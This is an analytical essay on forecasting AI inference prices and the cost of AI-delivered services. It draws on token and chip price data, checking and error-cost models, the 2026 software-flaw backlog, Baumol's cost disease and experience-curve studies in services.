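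The claim fits newer abilities better. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* summarises a talk from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The firm's data show the cost of a given level of intelligence falling 10- to 100-fold within 6 to 18 months. That is between about 5-fold and 10,000-fold a year, depending on how the ranges combine.

Appenzeller warned that the price decline might slow. Prices probably fall more slowly the longer models have had a given ability, which fits the much slower fall that Gundlach and colleagues found at low GPQA-Diamond scores. Once a small model can do a job for two cents per million tokens, a customer who uses a billion tokens pays $20, and hardly anyone would switch providers to save $10.

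The forecast price of a fixed ability should therefore fall quickly at first and then more slowly. If the price of reaching a recently achieved score falls 5.3-fold a year for two years and then twofold a year for three, the total fall is about 230-fold. A constant 5.3-fold annual fall would give 4,200-fold over the same five years. Both the two-year turning point and the constant rate are guesses, but the cheapest models have already departed from a constant rate.

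### Cheaper tokens on more expensive chips

In 2026 the price of tokens fell while the rent on the chips that produce them rose. The average price that American businesses pay for tokens, as tracked by the spending-management company Ramp, fell from $1.15 per million in March to $0.68 by September (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). An index from the data firm Silicon Data fell from $2.07 in late May to under $1 in October (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*).

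These indexes don't hold quality fixed. Among Ramp's customers, frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. If frontier models cost $1.80 per million tokens and the rest cost $0.40, that shift would cut the average price by 10%, from $1.14 to $1.03, even if no seller changed its prices.

Caching has a similar effect. An agent on a long task sends the model much of the same text at every step, and providers charge far less for text they have already processed and stored. On DeepInfra's price list, before discounts, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs $0.20 per million new input tokens and $0.006 per million cached ones. If cached text rises from half of a customer's input to nine tenths, the average input price falls by about three quarters, but the task may cost as much as before or more.

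Phillips attributes part of the drop to companies switching to open-weight models. Such switching can't directly explain Ramp's figure, which covers only spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Roytburg also notes that 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models.

Sellers also cut prices. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Its larger GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens in August, twice the price of the older GPT-5.4, according to CostPerPrompt's *Live AI API Pricing & LLM Cost Calculators* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol, which Inferse (2026) dates to 29 September, costs $2 for input and $10 for output. A trend line through OpenAI's list prices would slope up or down depending on which of these models it started from.

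Some of the cuts may not last. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash in August at an introductory $0.75 per million input tokens. That price is due to double on 1 January. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3 in September, but cancelled the increase three weeks beforehand. A forecaster who used Gemini's December price would be extrapolating from a temporary discount.

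Meanwhile, chips became more expensive to rent. Nebius, which rents out computing power, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21% from 1 October, as Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. Chip rents are also hard to measure. In mid-October, an Nvidia H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

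Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, takes the divergence between chip rents and token prices as a sign that AI companies are selling further and further below cost. That doesn't follow from these prices alone, because rents are charged per hour and the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour can change. If rents rise 20% and token prices fall 41%, a provider keeps the same margin as long as each chip produces about twice as many tokens per hour. A shift towards smaller models could account for much of that increase. Also, providers that own their chips or rent them on long contracts don't pay the current hourly rate.

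Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total covers more than inference, so it doesn't isolate the cost of inference. Inference prices also have to recover the cost of training. In a sample of 18 models, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found that a 1% higher training cost was associated with a 0.43% higher inference price, though the estimate is of borderline statistical significance.

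The best available substitute for cost is probably the lowest price any established host charges for a given open-weight model, since competition keeps margins thin. Even that price may not reflect cost, because hosts also run promotions. DeepInfra, for example, was selling DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at up to 51% off.

### What could slow the fall

A shortage of chips can hold prices up for a year or two. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build, so supply responds slowly to a surge in demand. Phillips expects AI to become more expensive to provide as borrowing costs rise and opposition to data centre construction grows. A shortage would probably affect prices much as the lithium shortage of 2022 did, when battery prices rose for a year but their long-term decline continued. Forecasters should therefore allow for a shortage when predicting prices in 2028, but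 can mostly ignore the possibility for 2035.

Electricity already limits how far the prices of the cheapest models can fall. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy used per output token at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, depending on the model. A million tokens therefore use 0.1 to 2 kilowatt-hours, or 1 to 20 cents of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Llama 3.2 3B sells for 2 cents per million output tokens, so electricity may account for half its price or more. Another tenfold fall in price would require much less energy per token. Chips keep getting more efficient, so the limit is not permanent. It hardly affects frontier models. GPT-6.1 Sol sells for $10 per million output tokens, so even 20 cents of electricity would be 2% of its price.

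Models also probably cannot keep shrinking at their recent pace. According to *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), the ability that developers fit into a model of a given size doubles about every three months, so the smallest model with a given ability gets about 16 times smaller every year. After five years, a job that now needs a trillion parameters would need about a million, some 3,000 times fewer than Llama 3.2 3B has. That seems very unlikely, because a model's parameters have to store the information the job requires. Models for simple tasks should reach their minimum size first, and the price of achieving low test scores is already falling more slowly.

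Research may also yield less over time. Tadepalli notes that developers can make some improvements only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data or correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Efficiency has kept improving partly because developers have more than doubled their research staff each year, and they can't do that for long. Tadepalli's central estimate implies that if staff growth slowed to 20% a year, software efficiency would eventually improve by only about 1.2-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold now, unless AI systems took over more of the research.

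### What could speed it up

New chips bring large gains in performance per dollar, but the gains come in jumps. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips became the bulk of new spending. Blackwell chips are partly specialised for inference, because they can calculate with 4-bit numbers where earlier models typically used 16-bit ones. Appenzeller expected this change to improve performance at least fourfold. Chip designers cannot halve the number of bits many more times, since two more halvings would leave one bit per number.

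Providers also need time to replace their old chips. Gartner forecasts costs under separate scenarios for the most advanced chips and for a blend of available chips, and costs are considerably higher with the blend. Forecasters should expect a newly announced chip to take several years to have its full effect on prices.

AI systems that do AI research could have a much larger effect. Better AI would make research faster, and faster research would produce better AI. Tadepalli asks whether this loop could sustain an accelerating rate of progress with no additional chips or human researchers. This would require each doubling of cumulative research to more than double AI's efficiency, and AI to take over research tasks quickly enough. The central estimate is that each doubling raises efficiency 2.1-fold, barely above the threshold. Progress accelerated in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different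 assumptions. Tadepalli cautions that this figure is not a probability, because the evidence is too weak to support one.

If the loop did take hold, even the fast end of the five-year range could be too slow for software. Whether progress accelerated in the simulations depended heavily on how fast efficiency is improving now. It accelerated in 85% of the simulations with the fastest gains and in none of those with the slowest. Tadepalli bases that rate mainly on the fall in the price of open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, which Gundlach and colleagues measured from 35 price points. Two or three more years of comparable price data would narrow both the ordinary forecast and the estimate of whether progress will accelerate.

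## Adding up the cost of a service that AI delivers

A forecaster can go from the price of inference to the cost of a whole service by listing the service's cost components, projecting each one with the rule that fits its own past costs, and adding up the results. One component might follow an experience curve, while another rises with wages and a third stays flat.

The alternative is to fit one rule to the total cost. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) calls this using a composite learning rate. It gives inaccurate forecasts when the components' costs fall at different speeds, because the slower ones gradually make up more of the total. Suppose half of a product's cost is equipment that gets 4% cheaper every year, and the other half is installation that never gets cheaper. The total falls 2% in the first year. Extending that rate for 50 years gives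 a cost of 36% of today's level, but forecasting the two components separately and adding them gives 56%.

### Why wind has a floor and solar does not

Baumgärtner and Farmer use the component method to forecast the cost of solar and wind electricity. They start from the formula

cost per megawatt-hour = (investment × capital charge + operating cost) / output

where investment is the cost of building the plant, the capital charge is the percentage of it that investors need back each year, and operating cost and output are yearly amounts. They then split the investment into the main equipment, meaning solar modules or wind turbines, and everything else, such as installation, permits and grid connection (called "installation costs" below).

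Solar modules and solar installation both became about 12% cheaper a year. Wind turbines became about 4% cheaper a year, but average installation costs for wind have not fallen in almost three decades. If these trends continue, wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and then level off near $35. That $35 is a cost floor, because the total cannot fall below it unless costs other than the turbines also fall. Solar has no such floor in the forecast. One suggested explanation is that turbines became cheaper largely by becoming bigger, which also made them harder to install, while solar panels have stayed about the same size.

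Baumgärtner and Farmer collected about 20,000 figures from published sources covering the past 70 years. The paper's introduction says the data cover 65 countries for solar and 68 for wind, but its methods section gives 102 and 111. Sources rarely report installation costs directly, so Baumgärtner and Farmer subtracted the price of the equipment from the total investment. For wind, they used turbine prices from a year and a half earlier, because developers order turbines well before a wind farm opens. Wind installation costs fell by only about 1.5% with each doubling of a country's own wind capacity, too little to distinguish reliably from zero. There was still no clear decline when they used lags from zero to three years. Solar installation costs fell by about 22% with each doubling of global capacity.

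They also ran hindcasts from five-year windows of data. The hindcast errors for national installation costs were about as large as the models implied. The global trends were harder to test, because there are only two and both records are short. The real data also could not show that the component method beats a simpler model, because solar installation costs in the 42 countries moved together so closely that their records contained only about as much information as five independent ones.

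The evidence for forecasting each part of the cost separately therefore comes mainly from a simulation. Baumgärtner and Farmer generated artificial cost histories and forecast costs 15 years ahead in 5,000 runs. When one component fell by about 10% a year and the other stayed level, separate forecasts were more accurate than a single trend, even with short records. When both fell at the same rate, separate forecasts were no more accurate, and with short records they were slightly less accurate. In a service that combines AI with people's work, the components' rates differ far more than they do for wind, so forecasting them separately should be worthwhile.

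The wind floor has a stronger basis than the floors energy modellers set for solar, because it comes from a specific component with a long, flat record, but it could still be wrong. Suppose that solar modules and installation cost the same in 2000, and a forecaster assumed that installation costs would stay flat while modules became 12% cheaper a year. The forecast of their combined cost in 2020 would have been about seven times too high.

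### A $100 service

Suppose a service costs $100, of which $20 is AI, $50 is people checking the AI's work and $30 is overhead and liability. The other $80 is the residual cost, which cheaper AI does not reduce. The table shows the total cost under different assumptions, all of which keep the amount of AI used the same.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI price falls fivefold a year, residual fixed | $84.00 | $80.80 | $80.16 |
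| AI price falls twofold a year, residual fixed | $90.00 | $85.00 | $82.50 |
| AI price falls tenfold a year, residual fixed | $82.00 | $80.20 | $80.02 |
| AI price falls fivefold, residual falls 10% a year | $76.00 | $65.60 | $58.48 |
| AI price falls fivefold, residual rises 3% a year | $86.40 | $85.67 | $87.58 |

If AI prices fall fivefold each year, the first year saves $16 of the $20 that cheaper AI could ever save. After that, the forecast depends almost entirely on the $80 residual. By the third year, the total differs by about $2.50 between a twofold and a tenfold annual fall in AI prices, but by $29 between the two scenarios in which the residual changes. In the last row, the service is cheapest in the second year and then gets more expensive, which can happen if wages rise as in Baumol's account of services.

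The large uncertainty in five-year AI price forecasts matters as little here as it did for the translation agency, but a 10% error in the residual would change the total by $8. The worst mistake would be to assume that the total keeps falling by 16% a year, as it does in the first year. That would put it at $59 after three years, more than $20 below the correct sum.

*How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024), a study of battery costs, gives a formula for an experience curve with a floor that can itself move:

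cost = (C₀ − F₀) × (x/x₀)^(−b) + F

C₀ and F₀ are today's cost and floor, x/x₀ is the growth in cumulative production, b is the experience exponent and F is the floor at the future date. In the $100 service, F₀ is $80 and only the other $20 follows the curve. The formula is useful mainly because it requires a forecast of F. Many forecasts of AI services omit F and so implicitly assume that the floor is zero or will never change.

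The error range for the total cost also depends on whether the errors in its components are correlated. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* notes that the learning rates of different components often are. Baumgärtner and Farmer found no significant correlation between equipment and installation costs, so they could treat the errors as independent. In an AI service, a better model might cut both the AI bill and the cost of checking the output. The range for the total should then be wider than if the errors were independent.

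### What checking and errors cost

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. The test comes from OpenAI. For 220 of the tasks they also estimated what the work would cost if an expert reviewed the model's output and redid the task whenever the output was not good enough:

cost = model + review + (1 − success rate) × redoing the task

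An expert working alone cost $361 per task on average, and reviewing a model's work cost $86. Before review, GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, 474 times less than the expert. Graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% of tasks, the average total is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. That is only 1.18 times cheaper than the expert alone, and making GPT-5 free would lower the total by just 76 cents.

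GPT-4o was much cheaper, at about 7 cents a task, but succeeded only 12.5% of the time. The total came to about $402, more than the cost of not using AI.

Better models will raise the success rate, but even with a model that always succeeded, the $86 review would remain, so the work could become at most 4.2 times cheaper. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) does the same calculation in hours instead of dollars and finds a limit of 3.6 times. Both limits are examples of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that does not speed up limits the speed of the whole.

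The GDPval estimate is too harsh on the models in some ways. It counts work as a failure unless it beats the expert's, though graders most often rated GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but worse. Reviewers would also get faster with practice. On the other hand, the formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. A fuller version is

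cost per finished task = m + h + (1 − p) × [d × r + (1 − d) × u]

- m is the AI cost per task.
- h is the cost of checking, or hours times the hourly wage.
- p is the share of tasks that the AI gets right.
- d is the share of errors that the check catches.
- r is the cost of repairing an error that the check catches.
- u is the cost of an undetected error.

After one year, the $100 service costs $84, including $4 for AI. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. Each check costs $41 and catches 90% of errors, a repair costs $100, and an undetected error costs $1,000 in refunds and claims. Checking and repairs then average $50 per service, as before, and undetected errors average $10, which is part of the $30 for overhead and liability.

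| | 90% right | 90% right, AI ten times cheaper | 99% right | 99% right, no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $4.00 | $0.40 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Checking | $41.00 | $41.00 | $41.00 | $0 |
| Repairs | $9.00 | $9.00 | $0.90 | $0 |
| Undetected errors | $10.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Other overhead | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| **Total** | **$84.00** | **$80.40** | **$66.90** | **$34.00** |

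Making the model ten times cheaper saves $3.60. Raising its reliability from 90% to 99% saves $17.10 even if the firm keeps checking everything. The firm could then also sensibly stop checking, which saves another $32.90. Dropping the check at 90% reliability would have raised the total to $124, because one task in ten would contain a mistake that costs $1,000.

On these numbers, checking saves money only if the AI gets more than about 5% of tasks wrong. This threshold depends heavily on the cost of an undetected error. At $10,000 per error, it would be about 0.5%, so a firm with the 99% reliable model should keep checking. Two services could therefore use the same model at the same price and have very different cost floors.

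The cost of checking may therefore drop suddenly rather than fall smoothly. Lijo models a reviewer who chooses how long to look for errors, assuming that the chance of missing one shrinks exponentially with time. Each tenfold fall in the model's error rate saves the same amount of checking time, about 2.3 times the average time it takes to find an error. Improving accuracy from 90% to 99% thus saves as much as improving it from 99% to 99.9%. This continues until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile and its cost drops to zero.

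A firm also has to find out when it has reached that point. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule under which a firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below a threshold if it audits about (3 ÷ threshold) tasks and finds no errors. That is about 60 audits for the 5% threshold and about 650 for the 0.5% threshold. The firm has to repeat this for each kind of task, and probably for each new model, so frequent model changes could slow the fall in checking costs.

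### Whether AI can remove the residual cost

The $80 residual is only assumed to stay fixed, and more capable AI may do the checking too. Lijo had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, after planting errors in some of them. When Sonnet looked up every line, it caught every planted error. Claude Haiku 5.5, which drafted the briefs, made no errors of its own in 140 of them. The study used more than 540 model sessions, which cost $9.27 in total at list prices, or less than two cents each.

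At that price, an AI check could catch fewer errors than a person and still lower the total cost. Suppose an AI check costing 50 cents replaces the person's $41 check, and the drafting model is still right 90% of the time. If the AI catches 90% of errors, as the person did, the total falls from $84 to $43.50. The AI would only have to catch 45% of errors to match the $84 total. If each undetected error cost $10,000, it would have to catch 86% to match the cost of using a person.

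Company filings are a favourable case because the reviewer can look up the correct answer for every figure. In a contract, a reviewing model may miss the same subtle mistakes that the drafting model made. Its thoroughness can also depend on what it has been told about the draft. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error, though the true rate was 30%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. None did when the reviewer had the true rate. Instructing the reviewer to treat the 3% rate as unverified did not help.

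People may also need to check less of the output. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on regulated firms, found that a reviewer had to check everything from a plain AI tool but only 49% of the output once the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence. Having the tool verify its own work lowered that share only to 44% and took 2.3 times as long, and it was the only option that exceeded the permitted error rate. Halving the $41 cost of the check would save more money than eliminating the cost of the AI.

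Some components could disappear if firms redesign the service. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that whoever produces a document can structure it once so that every later reader can check it more cheaply. For example, a translation agency could link each clause to its source text. It could also offer an unchecked translation when clients only want to know what a contract says, and have a translator check only the clauses they intend to sign. A forecast based on today's list of components would not include either change.

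Two papers give reasons to expect part of the residual cost to last. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that automatic checking does not remove the work of specifying what the customer wants, since a test can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the right one is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking gets more expensive as experts become scarce and mistakes take longer to come to light. Firms will then be tempted to use unchecked work and let the risks build up, which for a while would look the same as AI removing the residual cost.

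Falling spending on checking is therefore weak evidence by itself. Several other observations would show that the residual was really shrinking:

- The total cost falls by more than the AI bill. In the $100 example, cheaper AI alone can never bring the cost below $80, so a cost of $65 would mean that something else had changed.
- Hours of checking per task fall, while blind audits of the finished work find no more errors than before.
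- Insurers cover work that no person has checked without charging more for it.
- Experts need less time per task with each new model. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) separates an expert's time alone from the time with AI on the GDPval tasks, and counts prompting, monitoring, correction and waiting. Repeating this every year would measure the trend directly.

A forecaster without such evidence should forecast a wide range for the residual, even though this makes the forecast look much less precise. Holding the residual at $80 for ten years would assume that AI learns to do none of the checking in that time, and applying the AI price trend to it would assume that liability and customer relations get cheaper as fast as tokens.

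### Software security in 2026

To remove a security flaw from software, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real, report it to the software's maintainers and write a fix, which users then have to install. AI has made finding flaws cheap. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports that a system from the security company Chainguard, running Anthropic's Mythos model, validated more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project in six hours.

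Developers have not fixed software flaws as quickly as AI has found them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, and the security site Openwall (2026) quoted the figures for May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
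| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, the net total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, while the number patched grew by about three a day. At that rate of patching, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no new reports arrived. Confirming flaws is also slow. By November, the models had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step".

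The counts are rough. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms, and maintainers may decide that a real flaw is not worth fixing. The November total also excludes duplicates that earlier totals included (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity, who writes for the security company VulnCheck, found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when Anthropic's detailed ledger showed only 202 as fixed. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as critical or high severity, while maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories, so someone still has to work out which reports are urgent.

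A backlog doesn't show what each fix costs, because it can grow even when fixes take fewer hours if there are many more flaws to fix. The number of flaws also matters for cost forecasts. Every confirmed flaw creates work for a maintainer, so making flaws cheaper to find can increase total spending on fixes even if each fix costs less.

Large companies seem to be coping better. In a May update, Anthropic says that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic sells the model these companies use, but the claim is plausible because the companies have paid engineers and control their own release schedules, while volunteers maintain much open-source software. Some of the patching process is also changing. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical,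 which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle. OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, has published a guide to using AI to fix flaws as well as find them.

The backlog of unpatched reports tripled between May and November. If AI were making the whole process cheap for open-source projects, patches would start to outnumber new reports and the backlog would shrink.

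## Judging how far a labour-heavy sector will follow

In most services, the costs that remain as AI gets cheaper are mainly people's pay, which tends to rise. A forecaster can use long price records to see how quickly pay has risen. To judge how much of the work AI could take over, the forecaster can look at how service firms learn and at what happened when earlier computers did part of a service's work.

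### Cost disease

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why services tend to become more expensive relative to goods. His explanation, cost disease, relies on two facts: productivity grows faster in some sectors than in others, and all sectors compete for the same workers.

In a simple example, a factory worker and a music teacher both earn $100 a day. Productivity in the factory grows 3% a year, so it roughly doubles over 24 years, while the teacher still gives five lessons a day.

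| | At the start | After 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage in both jobs | $100 | $200 |
| Radios made per worker per day | 10 | 20 |
| Labour cost of a radio | $10 | $10 |
| Lessons given per teacher per day | 5 | 5 |
| Labour cost of a lesson | $20 | $40 |

The factory can double its wages without raising the price of a radio. The music school has to match those wages or lose its teachers, so a lesson that used to cost as much as two radios now costs as much as four. Teaching is no less efficient than before. A day's pay still buys five lessons, but it now buys 20 radios instead of ten.

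The relative price of a lesson rises by about the difference between productivity growth elsewhere and productivity growth in teaching. If productivity grows 3% a year elsewhere and not at all in teaching, the relative price rises about 3% a year. If teachers became 1% more productive each year, it would rise about 2% a year.

AI could therefore raise the price of services that it does not improve. If AI makes accountants and programmers much more productive and pay rises generally, home-care agencies will have to pay their workers more too. If AI holds wages down by displacing workers, cost disease will weaken. Helland and Tabarrok (2019) point out in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* that education and health care costs grew fastest between 1950 and 1970, when productivity growth elsewhere was highest.

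### What service prices have done

Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, found from US industry data for 1948 to 2001 that relative prices clearly rose in industries with stagnant technology, and that those industries' output fell relative to the rest of the economy.

Helland and Tabarrok compare consumer prices from 1950 to 2016, after adjusting for inflation. The last column converts their figures to yearly rates.

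| | Price in 2016 (1950 = 100) | Average yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Higher education | 586 | +2.7% |
| Schools | 534 | +2.6% |
| Health care, and professional services such as law | over 300 | over +1.7% |
| Car maintenance | 175 | +0.9% |
| New cars | about 50 | −1.0% |
| Home appliances | about 14 | −2.9% |

Services as a whole rose to 157, or about 0.7% a year, while goods fell to 53. A forecaster with no better information could assume that the human part of a service will get more expensive by 0.7% to 2.7% a year above inflation. These prices already include any savings from computers, so the underlying cost of human work probably rose faster.

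The car industry shows the difference between goods and services. Carmakers learned to build a car with less labour, but a mechanic still has to work on each one that breaks down.

Telecommunications, air travel and car rental are the only services in the official US data whose prices fell significantly. None of them requires much of a worker's time for each customer. Helland and Tabarrok distinguish between labour that goes into making a product and labour that is itself the product. Buyers care how long a doctor or a masseur spends with them, but not how many hours of work went into a car. A Beethoven string quartet still takes four players about 40 minutes, and the price of a quartet performance rose 23-fold between 1826 and 2010.

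Many services became more productive after they adopted computers. Triplett and Bosworth, in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries*, found that labour productivity grew faster after 1995 than in 1977–95 in 15 of 22 US service industries. Growth in services matched the economy-wide average, and they announced that "Baumol's Disease has been cured". Multifactor productivity, which compares output with labour, equipment and other inputs combined, went from almost no growth to 1.4% a year, so extra equipment was not the main reason for the improvement. In their book on the US services sector, they estimate that the use of information technology in services accounted for 80% of the technology's contribution to labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2001. Bosworth and Triplett (2007), in *The Early 21st Century U.S. Productivity Expansion is Still in Services*, report that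 productivity accelerated more in services than in goods over the decade to 2005.

That is encouraging for AI, but an average for all services is a poor guide to any one of them. The official category includes telecommunications as well as teaching, so its productivity can rise even if teaching's does not. Helland and Tabarrok find that manufacturing productivity grew sixfold relative to health, education and government services between 1950 and 2010. Real college prices more than doubled between 1980 and 2015, a period that includes the whole productivity boom.

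### Wages, waste or government

Economists disagree about how much of the rise in education and health care prices comes from cost disease. Helland and Tabarrok think most of it does, and they reject the popular view that waste is to blame. Administration stayed at about 16% of spending at US public colleges from 1980 to 2014, and the share for buildings and equipment fell from 9% to about 7%, despite politicians' complaints about climbing walls and lazy rivers. Costs also rose at similar rates in colleges, which compete for students, and in state schools, which mostly do not.

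Spending on instruction per schoolteacher rose 2.6-fold after inflation between 1950 and 2013, and nine tenths of that spending was pay and benefits. Between 1980 and 2007, spending per pupil doubled but staff per pupil rose by only 25%, so most of the increase came from a higher cost per employee.

Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High* accepts these facts but argues that government spending greatly amplified the effect by increasing demand for teachers and medical staff, and therefore their pay. Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, similarly blames governments for subsidising demand while restricting supply. Kling also notes that health spending has risen at the same rate in most developed countries, which casts doubt on this explanation. But patients in most of those countries pay little of the cost themselves, so their governments' policies may not differ much.

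Helland and Tabarrok note that Americans now have more teachers per pupil and more doctors per head, even though both cost more. If rising costs alone had pushed up prices, people should have bought less. Cost disease fits better, because the productivity growth that raises wages also makes people richer, so they can buy more despite higher prices. This is a good argument against waste as the main cause, but a weak one against subsidies, which also raise both price and quantity.

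The dispute matters for AI because saving a doctor's time does not always make a visit cheaper. If AI halves the time each patient takes, every doctor can see twice as many patients, and competition should bring the price down. But if insurers or governments pay most of the bill, patients may book enough extra visits to fill the doctors' free hours, and the price might hardly move.

### Experience curves inside service firms

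Practice could offset rising wages if it made service workers steadily more efficient, as it did in aircraft factories. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, looked for an experience curve in 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania. Ten franchisees owned the stores, which all belonged to one chain. In a year and a half of weekly data, unit cost fell significantly as a store gained experience.

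The stores also lost their knowledge quickly. Darr and colleagues suggested that high staff turnover might explain this, though their data did not confirm it. What one store learned lowered costs at other stores only if they had the same owner.

Estimates of forgetting can easily be too high. kingcnut's blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* describes two estimates for wartime shipyards. Argote, Epple and a colleague calculated that a yard lost 15 to 25% of its knowledge a month. Peter Thompson later controlled for other factors and got 3 to 6%. A yard that built no ships for a year would keep at most 14% of its knowledge by the earlier estimate, but about 50 to 70% by the later one.

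Even slow forgetting limits how much a firm can save through experience. If a firm handles q cases a month and loses a fraction δ of its accumulated knowledge each month, its effective experience stops growing at q/δ, where it forgets as much as it learns. For a clinic that treats 100 patients a month and loses 5% of its knowledge each month, that limit is the equivalent of 2,000 patients, although it would have treated 12,000 after ten years. At a learning rate of 20%, an ordinary experience curve, which ignores forgetting, would then underestimate the clinic's costs by 44%.

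Surgeons improve with practice too. *Learning curve in minimally invasive mitral valve surgery* covers 200 heart valve operations at one hospital. The surgeon clamps the main artery during part of each operation, and a shorter clamp time is better for the patient.

| Operations | Average clamp time | Average time in intensive care | Technical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 115 minutes | 56 hours | 16% |
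| 51–100 | 105 minutes | 61 hours | 20% |
| 101–150 | 99 minutes | 47 hours | 9% |
| 151–200 | 96 minutes | 36 hours | 8% |

The number of operations completed rose sevenfold between the middle of the first group and the middle of the last. That implies roughly 6% less clamp time and 15% less time in intensive care each time the number of operations doubled. The surgeons may have improved more, because the share of patients who needed another procedure at the same time rose from 14% to 30%. Better equipment could also account for some of the improvement.

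Evidence on hospital costs is harder to interpret. *Hospital costs fell as numbers of LVADs were increasing* covers patients who received mechanical heart pumps at Oslo University Hospital. Excluding the pump, the cost of treatment fell by about $14,000, or 3.6%, with each additional patient. That trend could not have lasted, since a steady fall of $14,000 per patient would have brought the cost to zero after about 28 patients. The earliest patients also had longer stays and more invasive treatment before they received a pump, so they would have cost more even if the staff had learned nothing.

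Many services also accumulate experience slowly. In *Experience Curve With the Cone Procedure for Ebstein’s Anomaly*, Chiu, El Azfi and colleagues (2024) applied BCG's experience curve to the repair of a rare heart defect, which they say was its first use in health care. Their study covers 115 patients at Boston Children's Hospital over 11 years. At that pace, the hospital would need another 11 years to double its experience. Even a 20% learning rate would then cut costs by only 2% a year, just enough to offset a 2% annual rise in wages.

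### Shared and local learning

Pizza stores learned from other stores with the same owner, while solar factories around the world seem to have shared much of what they learned. *The structure of technological learning* shows how much this difference can matter within a single product.

The stack, where electricity splits the water, accounts for less than half the cost of an electrolyser project. The rest is supporting equipment, design and construction. Factories mass-produce the stacks, so the paper assumes a learning rate of 20% for them and 10% for everything else. It then compares global learning, in which each project lowers the non-stack costs of later projects anywhere in the world, with local learning, in which it lowers them only for later projects in the same region.

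The difference is about $215 per kilowatt in 2030 for the United States, which has high costs and relatively few projects, and negligible for China, where these costs are already low. If learning is local, the United States would have to build about 54 gigawatts itself to bring the non-stack cost down to $1,000 per kilowatt. If learning is global, the world would have to build 189 gigawatts, but projects in any country would help lower American costs.

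These results follow from assumed learning rates, so they don't prove that learning is local. Rooftop solar offers some real-world evidence that it is. Americans still pay much more than Germans or Australians for things such as permits and installation, although buyers in all three countries can get similar panels.

AI models are an extreme case of shared learning. When a developer releases a better one, a hospital in Ohio and a law firm in Delhi can use it the same day, even if neither has used AI before. But each still has to fit the model into its own work, and what it learns in doing so may not spread to other organisations.

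Suppose the first hospital to adopt an AI system spends $1 million integrating it, and this cost falls by 10% with each doubling of relevant experience. The thousandth hospital's cost depends on how much of the earlier hospitals' experience carries over to it.

| Where experience accumulates | Cost for the 1,000th hospital |
|---|---|
| Every hospital learns from all earlier ones | $350,000 |
| Ten contractors each learn from their own 100 hospitals | $500,000 |
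| Each hospital learns only from its own projects | $1,000,000 |

The middle row resembles the pizza franchises and seems the most realistic. Software companies and consultants take what they learn from one customer to the next, but they have good reason to keep it from competitors. A forecaster could test this by comparing what a contractor charged its tenth and hundredth customers for similar work.

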